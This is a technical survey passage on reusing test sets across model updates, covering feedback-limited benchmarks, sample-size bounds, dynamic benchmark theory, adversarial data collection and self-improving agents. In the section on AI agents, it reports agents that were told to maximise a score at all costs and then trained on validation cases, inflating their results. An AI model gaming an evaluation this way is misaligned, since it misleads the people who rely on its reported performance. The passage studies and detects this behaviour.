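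Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only if a model beats the best earlier score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 3 points and a starting score of 50%, one of the random models would soon set a record by reaching 53%. The next record would require 56%, which random answers almost never reach on 1,000 questions. The developer would therefore learn almost nothing about the other models and have little to combine.

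Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the Ladder's report to a single bit, which tells the developer only whether a model beat the best so far. Their developers were AI agents that wrote training code for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. On unseen data, agents given one-bit feedback did as well as those given exact scores, or slightly better. The agents were often choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect without exact scores.

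A company can build the same idea into its release process. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which a team writes a release condition, such as a gain of at least 2 points over the old model. The system calculates how many labelled cases the team needs and reports only whether each version passes. After an agreed number of versions, it requires a new test set, and the developers may then study the old one. Alternatively, the system can provisionally accept every version and send the pass-or-fail results to an address that the developers can't read, so that later versions can't depend on them.

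### How many cases twenty updates need

Suppose a team plans 20 updates (k = 20). It wants every test score to be within 2 percentage points of the model's true accuracy (ε = 0.02), and will accept a 5% chance that at least one is not (δ = 0.05).

If the updates ignore the test results, the union bound applies as it stands. Setting 2k · exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(800) / 0.0008 ≈ 8,360 cases.

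If developers learn whether each version passed, the second version can depend on the first result, so there are two possible second versions. There are four possible third versions, eight possible fourth versions, and so on up to 2¹⁹ possible twentieth versions. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million. If nothing else about the test cases reaches the developers, the team could in principle list all of these versions before collecting any cases. The union bound therefore works again, provided it covers the whole list:

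n = ln(2 · (2²⁰ − 1)/δ) / (2ε²) = 17.55 / 0.0008 ≈ 21,900 cases.

The team could instead collect fresh cases for every update. Each of the 20 test sets may then fail with a probability of only δ/20, which takes about 8,360 cases per set:

n = 20 · ln(2 · 20/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 167,000 cases.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) gives the formulas for independent updates and for fresh data. Renggli and colleagues use the count of pass/fail histories, and the same count works for other kinds of feedback.

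| What developers learn after each update | Possible versions | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 8,360 |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set after five passes | 21,699 | 17,100 |
| Pass or fail | About 1 million | 21,900 |
| One of five grades | About 24 trillion | 43,100 |
| Anything, but with fresh cases every time | 20 | 167,000 |
| The exact score | About 10¹⁰⁴ | 304,500 |

Pass/fail feedback requires about two and a half times as many test cases as no feedback, but less than a seventh as many as replacing the test set every time. Under this argument, reporting exact scores on one test set requires more cases than replacing it every time. These sizes protect against even a developer who is trying to overfit, so a well-meaning team could often manage with fewer.

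Whether labelling 21,900 cases is practical depends on how long each label takes. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds each. The freelancers in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues labelled about 20 cases a day, and at that rate 21,900 cases would take three years. ease.ml/ci can reduce the number of labels by up to a factor of 100 for common release conditions. One way to save labels is to accept only versions that change at most 10% of the old model's answers. The difference in accuracy then depends on few cases, so chance affects it less.

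The formula also shows how little a small test set guarantees. With 200 cases and a single model, the score is within 10 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. Over 20 updates with pass/fail feedback, the margin grows to 21 points.

### Bio-creep

If the release gate allows small losses, a model can slowly get worse even when every test is accurate. Suppose a new version may replace the old one if its accuracy is at most one point lower. A team might want this rule so it can release a cheaper or faster model. If ten updates in a row each lose 0.8 points, accuracy falls from 93% to 85%, although every version met the condition. Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from clinical trials, where researchers often test whether a new drug is nearly as good as an existing one, which may itself have been approved in the same way.

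If each new version only has to match the original model, later updates can undo earlier gains. For example, after updates raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, later ones could lower it back to 80% and still pass. Requiring each version to match the best one so far prevents this, but the best score may be partly due to luck, and a good successor may then fail.

In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a new version has to beat the original model's AUC, the measure also used in the study of suicide risk, by a required amount that rises by 0.01 after each approval. A series of correct approvals should then mean a series of gains.

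### Fifty attempts on a hundred cases

Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The data had 100 variables, only six of which affected the outcome. The original model was already the best possible, so every proposed change made it worse. The developer had 50 attempts on the same 100 test cases, and each time gave some weight to an irrelevant variable. After an approval, the developer moved that variable's weight further in the same direction until a version failed.

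The uncorrected procedure applied an ordinary significance test with a 10% error rate to each version, as if it were the only one. In 75% of 400 simulations, it approved at least one worse model. By the end, its approvals implied that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer saw only whether each version passed. Limiting feedback to one bit therefore gives little protection unless the pass mark also accounts for how many attempts the developer gets.

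The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowed error among all the tests that could be run. With 15 pass/fail results, there are 32,767 possible tests, so a total allowed error of 10% leaves about 0.0003% for each. Very few real improvements can produce evidence that strong on a test set of ordinary size.

Feng and colleagues instead recycle part of the allowance. A version's share goes to later tests if it passes and is lost if it fails. In their simulations, 80% of the share went to the next test, and 80% of what remained went to the one after that, in case the next version failed. For example, if a version with a share of 2 percentage points passes, the next test gains 1.6 points and the following one gains 0.32.

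Recycling is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of making even one wrong approval. If the approved version is better, the approval was correct, so its share of the error allowance has not been used up. If the version is worse, the procedure has already made a mistake, and further mistakes do not count against the guarantee.

They also developed two refinements that use the similarity between successive versions. One adjusts for the overlap between versions tested during a run of failures. The other requires the developer to write down an update plan in advance. The system tests the planned models privately and sets an easier pass mark for real versions that resemble them. All the corrected procedures kept the rate of wrong approvals within 10% against the developer who was trying to overfit.

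A second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. The developer retrained a model on a growing dataset and could submit up to 15 versions for testing on 800 cases.

| Procedure | Updates approved on average |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, adjusted for similar versions | 5 |
| Recycling, with an update plan | 5.5 |

The average AUC of the final approved model was 0.80 with an update plan and 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction. Feng and colleagues then used hospital records to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure in intensive care, with 500 admissions as the test set. The procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

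These results show that a modest test set can support a series of releases if the improvements are large enough. The procedure needs far fewer cases than the 21,900 in the earlier calculation because it only has to avoid approving a bad version, and it can do so by rejecting many good ones. The earlier calculation had to keep every score within 2 points of the truth.

### Popular benchmarks have survived heavy reuse

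If ordinary development made test sets unreliable as fast as the theory allows, the best-known benchmarks should have become useless years ago. Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy on the new sets dropped by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% for ImageNet, but that the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

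The newer models also did better on the new test sets, although adaptive overfitting should have hurt them most, because their developers had seen the most results on the old test. The drops therefore seem to come mainly from small differences between the old and new images. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of serious overfitting when they compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants see results on one test set and the organisers rank them on another.

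Mania and colleagues attribute part of this to similarity between models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When two models get nearly the same images right and wrong, a lucky test set raises both scores together, so testing the second adds little new risk. Taking this into account, they estimated that the ImageNet test set could support at least four times as many models chosen in advance as the ordinary calculation suggests.

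Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, compatible with this one. Researchers mostly build on clear improvements and ignore everything else, so in effect they already follow the Ladder's rule.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect by training 36,000 models. In each run, they picked the best of 30 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, once using the test set and once using separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the CIFAR-10 score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the type of model. In nearly half the runs, both methods picked the same settings.

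The gain was larger on MRPC, a smaller language dataset in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. It ranged from 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as scores varied between runs, and only 13% of runs had no gain. Even so, the only change in the ranking of the eight models was that two neighbours swapped places.

This evidence is reassuring about picking the best of 30 settings, but it is weaker for an update loop because the search was random and no model depended on an earlier result. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more, and that they measured individual searches rather than years of reuse.

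### Evidence from AI agents and automatic prompt writing

The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested used earlier scores to decide what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. Their scores on the validation data stayed close to their scores on unseen data for all eight tasks. However, the validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 cases for most tasks and up to 50,000.

The researchers suspected that good strategies can be described briefly. They had another agent summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but had never seen the validation results. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Like pass/fail feedback, this limits overfitting because the number of possible short summaries is limited, so a strategy that fits into one cannot depend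 on many details of the validation cases.

The result changed when the researchers let the agents read the validation cases and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Some of these validation sets were also smaller or had deliberately wrong labels. Many agents then trained on the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these gains. Treating a failed reproduction as a sign of overfitting caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged six of the other 64, so a team could check its own suspiciously large gains this way.

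Automatic prompt optimisation is closer to how many teams now update their products. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used a program called GEPA to improve an assistant that answers questions with cited sources. A language model read records of the assistant's runs on 24 training tasks and rewrote its prompts. GEPA then chose among seven versions by their scores on 24 validation tasks. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics. In two more runs, it rose by 0.290 and 0.147 on the validation tasks, and by 0.130 and 0.112 on the new ones.

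The assistant had improved, but a team that looked only at the validation score in the first run would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the overstatement came from choosing the best of several prompts on few tasks with an unreliable grader. Scores varied so much between tasks that an average over 24 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the winning prompt's score was probably due partly to luck. Nearly half of that prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but memorisation does not seem to explain the overstatement, because the list did not help even on those questions, where the score rose by only 0.090.

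Other studies of prompt optimisation found smaller gaps. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the cases used for tuning and 5.2 on test cases. The two gains were almost equal on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (2.9 and 2.6 points), but not on the other benchmarks (15.0 and 8.9). *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found no noticeable gap between 150 clinical notes used to refine prompts and 150 new ones. However, it measured how closely the outputs of different prompts matched, which would not reveal mistakes they shared.

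Lumer and colleagues also found a reason not to withhold too much feedback. GEPA's score on new tasks rose by 0.075 when it received separate comments on each part of the task, such as whether a link worked and whether the source supported the claim, but fell by 0.021 when it received a single number instead. Each result is an average of only two runs. Bertran's agents succeeded with a single bit of feedback, perhaps because they could use large training sets to find out what was going wrong. A prompt writer with 24 examples depends much more on the comments.

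### Small suites of failures

The reassuring results do not carry over fully to small suites of production failures, and the clearest difference is size. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, each of which would pass 80% of similar cases. On a suite of 50 cases, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average if their mistakes are independent. Similarity between the prompts reduces this inflation but does not remove it. If any two prompts agree on 85% of the cases, like the ImageNet models, the best will still score about 86%. With the same level of agreement on 50,000 cases, the best will score only about 0.2 points above 80%.

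Developers also need to read the suite's failures to understand them, and they may then add a line to the prompt for each one. *TextReg* (2026) describes this as a typical way for prompts to overfit, as they grow longer and collect narrow instructions that fit particular examples. Such a prompt can still do well on unseen cases from the same source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks. A hidden test set drawn from last month's failures might therefore miss a problem that users would encounter the next month.

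Many teams also look at more than one score. A release report may list accuracy, tone, safety and cost, each broken down by type of request. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens the Ladder's protection. Suppose three versions of a shop's assistant have these error rates:

| Version | Questions about returns | Questions about customs | Average |
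|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Each version is the best by one of the three measures, so a Ladder that tracks all three would report on every version. With a single score, a fixed margin limits how many times a new version can set a record. With several scores that users can weight as they like, the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of scores. In the worst case, the number of test cases needed then grows with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas with a single score it grows only with the logarithm. For 10,000 submissions, the square root is 100 and the natural logarithm is about 9.

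Allouah and Duchi tested this with an attack on four language-model benchmarks. They built thousands of combinations of two models by choosing at random which model answered each question, then used the reported results to assemble a final combination by majority vote. The final combination wrongly came first in 48.5% of trials when the benchmark reported only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when it reported the separate scores of every version that no earlier version had beaten on every score. The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

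Two assumptions matter even more for a suite of failures. All the formulas assume that the test cases are a random sample of the requests the team cares about, which a collection of failures is not, even if the developers never see it. The methods also assume that the world stays the same. In *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), several of whom helped design ease.ml/ci, list concept drift as something the system cannot handle. They also point out that its guarantee covers the worst case, a developer who tries to overfit, so it may require more test cases than an ordinary team needs.

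A team can still use known failures freely if it keeps them separate from the data it uses to measure overall quality. Hubis and colleagues designed ease.ml/meter for this arrangement. Developers can study an open validation set without restriction, while the system holds a hidden test set and reports only the approximate difference between the scores on the two sets. A large difference means that the team has overfitted the open set or that the two sets contain different kinds of cases.

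For an update loop, the open set can contain the collected failures, with all the detail developers need to fix them. The hidden set should be a random sample of recent traffic, and the team should grade the old and new versions on the same cases. The gap between the open and hidden scores will then reflect how the team chose the failures as well as any overfitting, so the change in the hidden score is the better guide to whether an update helped. After the planned number of releases, the team can add the hidden cases to the open set and draw a new sample, which also updates the test to match current requests.

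## Whether adding each round's failures keeps improving a model

Supporters of permanent tests expect improvements to accumulate, since each batch of failures covers a weakness that the last version still had, while supporters of protecting old behaviour expect many repairs to break something else. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed a simplified update loop in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* and found some truth in both expectations. If a team combines its versions by majority vote, three rounds can remove most of the errors, but further rounds may add nothing, and the latest version on its own may never improve.

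### The loop in mathematical form

The theory assumes that requests follow a fixed distribution D, that each request has one right answer, and that some classifier the developers could train would get every request right. They start from D₀, the distribution of an ordinary dataset. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a new classifier on the current mixture of data.
2. Collect its errors. Annotators can find all of them, and each appears as often as it does in D.
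3. Build the next mixture by giving equal weight to D₀ and to the errors of every version so far.

The second version therefore trains on half original data and half errors from the first version. The original data make up a third of the mixture for the third version, and so on.

Shirali and colleagues mostly study the majority vote of all the versions so far. Most product teams deploy only the latest version, so a guarantee about the vote does not apply to the model they deploy.

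### A learner that never repeats an error

Suppose first that training always produces a classifier with no errors on its own training mixture. The first version can still fail on kinds of requests missing from the original data, such as customs questions at a shop that had sold only domestically. Those failures enter the mixture, so every later version will classify them correctly.

Therefore, no two versions ever get the same request wrong. A vote of three fails only if at least two are wrong on the same request, so the vote of the first three versions is always right.

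The latest version has no such guarantee, because it can make new errors on requests that no mixture has covered yet. But the error sets of different versions never overlap, so their error rates add up to at most 100%. Fewer than 20 versions can therefore have an error rate above 5%, although one of these could come after many good versions.

### A learner with a small error rate

Now suppose that each version may get up to a share ε of its own mixture wrong. To keep the algebra short, let the original data match real requests exactly, so D₀ = D. Write E₀, E₁ and E₂ for the sets of requests that the first three versions get wrong. Training then guarantees

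P(E₀) ≤ ε

½ P(E₁) + ½ P(E₁ | E₀) ≤ ε

⅓ P(E₂) + ⅓ P(E₂ | E₀) + ⅓ P(E₂ | E₁) ≤ ε.

Each probability in the second line is at most 2ε, and each in the third is at most 3ε. The vote fails only where two error sets overlap, and the overlaps are

P(E₀ and E₁) ≤ ε · 2ε = 2ε²

P(E₀ and E₂) ≤ ε · 3ε = 3ε²

P(E₁ and E₂) ≤ 2ε · 3ε = 6ε².

The vote's error is therefore at most 11ε². If ε is 5%, the vote's error is at most 2.75%, a little over half the maximum for the first version alone. This guaranteed advantage grows as ε shrinks and disappears when ε is above about 9%.

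The guarantee for the latest version gets weaker every round. After t batches of errors, original data make up only 1/(t + 1) of the mixture, so a version can meet its target error rate ε on the mixture while getting up to (t + 1)ε of real requests wrong. With ε = 5%, this limit is 15% for the third version and 100% for the twentieth, which guarantees nothing. If the team kept the original data at half of every mixture, the limit would be 10% in every round.

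### Why more rounds may add nothing

Shirali and colleagues also proved that the vote can get stuck. With ε at 5% and 3,200 equally common requests, for example, each of the first 40 versions in their construction gets 40 requests wrong. One of these requests is the same for every version, and no other version gets the remaining 39 wrong.

Each version gets 1.25% of the original data wrong. On the collected errors of any earlier version, it misses only the shared request, which is one in 40, or 2.5%. Its error on any weighted mixture of these parts is therefore at most 2.5%, which is within its 5% allowance.

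Each update fixes the model's answers to 39 requests and introduces errors on 39 others that every earlier version had answered correctly. After 20 rounds the team has collected 781 different failed requests, and the next version answers 780 of them correctly. Its accuracy in use is 98.75%, the same as the first version's at launch.

After 40 versions, old errors can return. The mixture now contains 40 different sets of errors, so at least one set makes up no more than a fortieth of it. Training may reproduce the old version that made those errors. That version would get that set wrong, plus the shared request in the other sets, and its error would still be within 5%. The loop can continue indefinitely, undoing old repairs as it makes new ones.

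The vote is wrong only on the shared request, so its error is 1 in 3,200, or 0.03%. Adding versions or changing their voting weights will not lower it. For a general ε, this minimum error is ε²/8. Three rounds guarantee an error of at most 11ε², which is of the same order, so in that sense three rounds are enough. But the two constants differ by a factor of 88, so later rounds could still bring a useful gain in a particular case.

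### Collecting the errors of the vote

In the construction, each version fails on the shared request and 39 others, while the vote fails only on the shared request. Shirali and colleagues therefore propose a two-level design that runs the three-round loop and adds the errors of its vote to the starting mixture for a second loop. A third loop starts from the original data and the errors of both earlier votes. The final answer is a majority vote of the three votes, for a total of nine rounds of training.

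This lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³, but the constant is large.

| Error on real requests | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| First version, at most | 5% | 1% |
| Third version alone, at most | 15% | 3% |
| Twentieth version alone, at most | 100% | 20% |
| Vote of three versions, at most | 2.75% | 0.11% |
| Vote of any number of versions, in the worst case at least | 0.03% | 0.001% |
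| Two-level vote, at most | 6.8% | 0.05% |

When ε is 5%, the two-level guarantee is worse than the one for a simple vote of three. It is better only when ε is below about 2%. Shirali and colleagues proved that a second level cannot square the error again, to the order of ε⁴, although they had hoped it would.

Boosting, an older technique, has no such floor. Each new classifier trains on the whole distribution, with extra weight on requests that the combined classifier handles badly, so a request that every version misses gains weight until one must classify it correctly. With ε at 5%, the guaranteed maximum error falls below 2% after ten rounds and to 0.03% after 20. But boosting requires sampling and reweighting the full range of requests, which a team usually can't do.

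### Wrong labels

All this assumes correct labels. Suppose 10% of requests have random labels, perhaps because annotators disagree. Any classifier with two possible answers will get half of these wrong, which is 5% of all requests. If ε is 5%, the classifier gets at most another 5% wrong among the correctly labelled requests. At least half of the collected failures therefore have random labels, and the share of random labels in the next mixture rises from 10% to at least 30%.

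A better learner makes this worse. When ε is 1%, at least five in six failures have random labels, and random labels make up at least 47% of the next mixture. Shirali and colleagues prove that this share stays substantial for a number of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by ε. Many of a good model's remaining "failures" are therefore likely to be labeling errors.

### Simulated rounds

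The lower bound proves that bad sequences exist but doesn't show whether they are common. To test ordinary training, Shirali and colleagues ran the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 times on sentence pairs from SNLI, a language inference dataset. They kept only examples that a first classifier had got right, so they knew a perfect score was possible. The vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets, even after 20 or more rounds.

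They also measured how closely each run resembled their construction. For every pair of versions, they took the examples that both got wrong and calculated the share that the vote also got wrong. On CIFAR-10, this score after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the score after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the error after 20. In both cases, the vote's early error predicted its final error poorly. Persistent shared mistakes therefore seem to be a cause of the floor in practice as well as in the proof.

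The networks were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 trainable weights, and a large pretrained model could fit the training examples far more easily. The researchers measured errors only on those examples, so the simulations do not show how well any model handles new ones.

### Twenty rounds with human writers

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection with three groups of paid workers. The workers wrote statements that either followed or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. The first group worked without a model. The second tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout. The third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything that group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements a round, and other workers checked the labels. The final test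 used nearly 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model.

For the first four rounds, statements written without a model were the best training data. By round 20, the order had reversed. Training on statements written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on statements written without a model. That implies an accuracy of about 79% for the no-model statements. Statements written against a fixed model gave an accuracy between the two, and people scored 93.2%. A different model, ALBERT, also did better with the updated-model data, reaching 85.8% compared with 83.1% with the no-model data.

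Gains after the third round do not contradict the theorem, which allows good sequences as well as bad ones. The early rounds also contained few examples, so later rounds helped partly by adding more. This loop was also less extreme than one that adds only failures, because the training data included statements that had not fooled the model and every retraining used the data from all earlier rounds.

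The improvement was also narrow. On two outside tests of the same skill, none of the three datasets made the model noticeably better than it was at the start. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because validation scores were levelling off.

### Failures, attempted failures and ordinary questions

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that gives clearer evidence of what failures contribute. Workers were randomly assigned to write either ordinary questions about a passage or questions meant to fool a model, with a bonus for each one that did. The researchers then built three training sets of 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model, BERT, the second was a random selection of the questions written to fool it, and the third contained ordinary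 questions.

The table gives the percentage of questions BERT answered exactly right after the researchers trained it on each set, alone or together with 23,100 original questions. SQuAD and TriviaQA are outside datasets.

| Training data | New questions that fooled the original BERT | Original validation questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.0 | 73.3 | 32.5 | 16.8 |
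| Failures only | 34.4 | 34.5 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
| Random attempts to fool | 37.7 | 46.4 | 51.9 | 24.7 |
| Ordinary new questions | 33.6 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 28.6 |
| Original + failures | 39.9 | 72.2 | 47.6 | 21.9 |
| Original + random attempts | 38.1 | 72.5 | 53.4 | 28.6 |
| Original + ordinary new questions | 33.4 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 30.9 |

The original model scores zero on the first test by construction. Training on failures alone raised that score to 34.4%, but training on ordinary questions raised it almost as much. On the other three tests, training on the failures gave the worst results of any new dataset. Including the workers' unsuccessful attempts improved results on every test, probably because those questions covered more of the task.

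Adding the original questions brought the score on the original validation set back to about 72%, whichever new questions they were combined with. On outside datasets, however, the adversarial questions were still less useful than ordinary ones. Overall, BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12 datasets.

Adding questions that BERT got wrong to the original training data lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger model, from 61.9% to 58.2% on SQuAD and from 47.5% to 38.8% on TriviaQA. Adding ordinary questions instead raised accuracy on both. The questions BERT got wrong did help on DROP, a dataset whose writers had also tried to write questions a model would get wrong.

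Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and Wallace and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary data did better for the first four rounds, so the two studies agree about the short run. But they used different tasks, so the long-run advantage that Wallace and colleagues found may not hold for question answering.

### Agents that learn from their own failures

Many newer systems let an agent rewrite its own instructions, tools or notes after it fails, without changing the language model's weights. These edits can also make the agent fail at tasks it used to complete.

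*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports ten rounds of such edits to a coding agent built on GPT-5.4. The system reran all 89 benchmark tasks each round, so it retested earlier successes as well as failures. The pass rate rose unevenly from 69.7% to 77.0% in the best round. Before each rerun, the editing agent listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. It predicted about half of the fixes that occurred but only 11% of the tasks that broke.

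The gain carried over to other models better than to other tasks. The same edits raised the scores of three other model families by 5 to 10 points on the original 89 tasks. On a second benchmark with 500 tasks, the edits raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks.

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each task, then tested the lesson on similar tasks, on tasks that only looked similar, and on archived tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons helped with the similar tasks but hurt on those that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more damage on the archived tasks than specific ones, and damage built up as the agent stored more lessons. Selecting lessons by whether they fixed the task that had prompted them made the buildup worse.

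Some harmful lessons became useful once the researchers narrowed the conditions for applying them. Tang and colleagues built a system that tries each lesson temporarily, then keeps, narrows or rejects it. It lost an average of 1.3% on archived successes, and 3.6% of the lessons it kept were harmful. *GRASP* (2026) uses a similar rule, accepting a note only if it fixes more failures than it causes.

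Learning from failures alone seems to teach agents little that they can use on other tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on streams of tasks that each model had failed three times in a row. The agents could learn only from failed attempts and received no feedback from the grader. They later solved some of the failed tasks, though a retry can also succeed by luck. Even after 800 tasks, they improved little or got worse on a fixed set of new tasks.

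One cause was misdiagnosis. In the four combinations of model and method that the researchers inspected by hand, between 25% and 53% of updates, depending on the benchmark, were based on a wrong diagnosis of the failure. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified, in four of five cases performance on new tasks was no better than with no lessons. Learning from successful attempts helped much more, though those attempts came from easier tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

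The order of the tasks can also affect whether a model improves. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that store lessons from web-browsing tasks. One method raised the average pass rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easy tasks, but that gain could be due to chance. The same method lowered the rate by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The shuffled result is more relevant to production, where failures arrive in whatever order users run into them.

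Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues retested tasks that the agents had solved earlier. *LifeMem* (2026) and *PATH-Bench* (2026) measure retention of earlier tasks as backward transfer, which compares an agent's score on an early task just after learning it with its score on that task after all its learning. A drop in the score means that later lessons caused forgetting.

### What carries over to deployed models

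The stall after three rounds may not occur in large pretrained models, because the proof lets each version make the most damaging errors its allowance permits. A pretrained model that learns to handle 39 customs questions will probably get better at the fortieth, and nothing forces it to forget 39 others.

The theorem's positive result is just as hard to apply. It assumes that annotators find every error, that labels are right, that the world stays the same, and that each version gets nearly all of its mixture right, including the new failures. BERT fell far short of the last assumption. After training on original questions and failures together, it still missed 60% of new questions of the kind that fool models. A majority vote also requires running several versions for every request, and it is hard to define when the answers are long texts.

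The failure score is still weak evidence of general improvement. In the construction, and to a lesser degree among Zhao and colleagues' agents, repairing old failures brought little or no improvement elsewhere.

There is also less to gain as a model improves. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, split the effect of an update into its effect on failed requests and its effect on successful ones. For simple pass-or-fail results, this becomes

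change in accuracy = Z · r − (1 − Z) · b,

where Z is the old failure rate, r is the share of failures that the update repairs and b is the negative flip rate. If a model fails 6.9% of requests and an update repairs half of those, accuracy rises only if the update breaks less than 3.7% of the successes. If the model fails 1%, the limit is 0.5%. An update loop that breaks the same small share of old successes every round will therefore help at first and then stop helping, even if it keeps repairing half of whatever still fails.

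Cai and colleagues show that a cautious release rule can similarly block further updates once a model is accurate enough. Their rule requires the gain on failed requests to exceed the maximum change allowed on successful ones, plus a margin for measurement error. With a maximum change of 2% and a total margin of 3 points, the rule can't approve any update to a model that is already more than about 95% accurate. Using each candidate's measured losses instead of the maximum change, or testing on a larger sample, raises this accuracy limit.

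## How to tell forgetting from a changed world or a changed test

A lower score on old cases can mean that the model has forgotten something, that the reference answers are out of date, or that a new grader is stricter. If the scores come from an old test set and a newer one, they may also differ because the mix of requests has changed. The right response depends on the cause, since training on old cases again helps only if the model has forgotten something.

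### A table of versions and periods

A team can separate several of these causes with a table that has a row for each model version and a column for each period. For each period, the team draws a random sample of requests, records the right answers and keeps the sample out of training and prompt writing. It then runs every version on every sample. The samples have to be random because a version would score zero on a sample of its own failures.

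Suppose the online shop's team sampled 1,000 requests in each of three periods and built a new version at the end of each period. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version gets right.

| | Period 1 cases | Period 2 cases | Period 3 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| Version 2 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Version 3 | 86 | 91 | 94 |

Each column shows how the model changed, because every version is tested on the same cases. The score falls from 95 to 92 to 86 on the period 1 cases and rises from 80 to 94 on the period 3 cases. Version 3 is nine points better than version 2 on the newest requests and six points worse on the oldest. The pooled averages for the three versions are 87.7, 90.0 and 90.3, so they show almost no difference between versions 2 and 3.

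Small differences may be due to chance. Version 3 scores two points lower than version 2 on the period 2 cases. If it got 70 cases wrong that version 2 got right, and 50 right that version 2 got wrong, the net loss of 20 is only 1.8 standard errors (20/√120), which is weak evidence of a real decline. The nine-point fall on period 1 is far too large to be due to chance.

Each row shows one fixed model's scores as the requests change. Version 1 falls from 95 to 80, which looks like drift, though the period 3 requests might just be harder. But version 3 scores eight points higher on period 3 than on period 1, so period 3 can't be 15 points harder for every version.

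We still can't tell from the table exactly how much of the fall is drift. If the two periods are equally hard, version 1 lost 15 points because the requests changed, and version 3 does eight points worse on requests from the past. If period 3 is five points harder for every version, the figures are 10 and 13. The scores determine only the sum of the two figures, which is 23 in both cases.

A change in the mix of requests can also cause all of version 1's decline. Suppose it answers 98% of questions about returns correctly and 68% of questions about customs duties. If customs questions make up 10% of requests in period 1 and 60% in period 3, its score falls from 95 to 80, even though its accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed. To check for this, the team can score each kind separately and weight the period 3 results by the period 1 mix, which in this example brings the score back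 to 95. If the reweighted score stays low, the questions or the right answers have changed within each kind.

### Re-labelling the old cases

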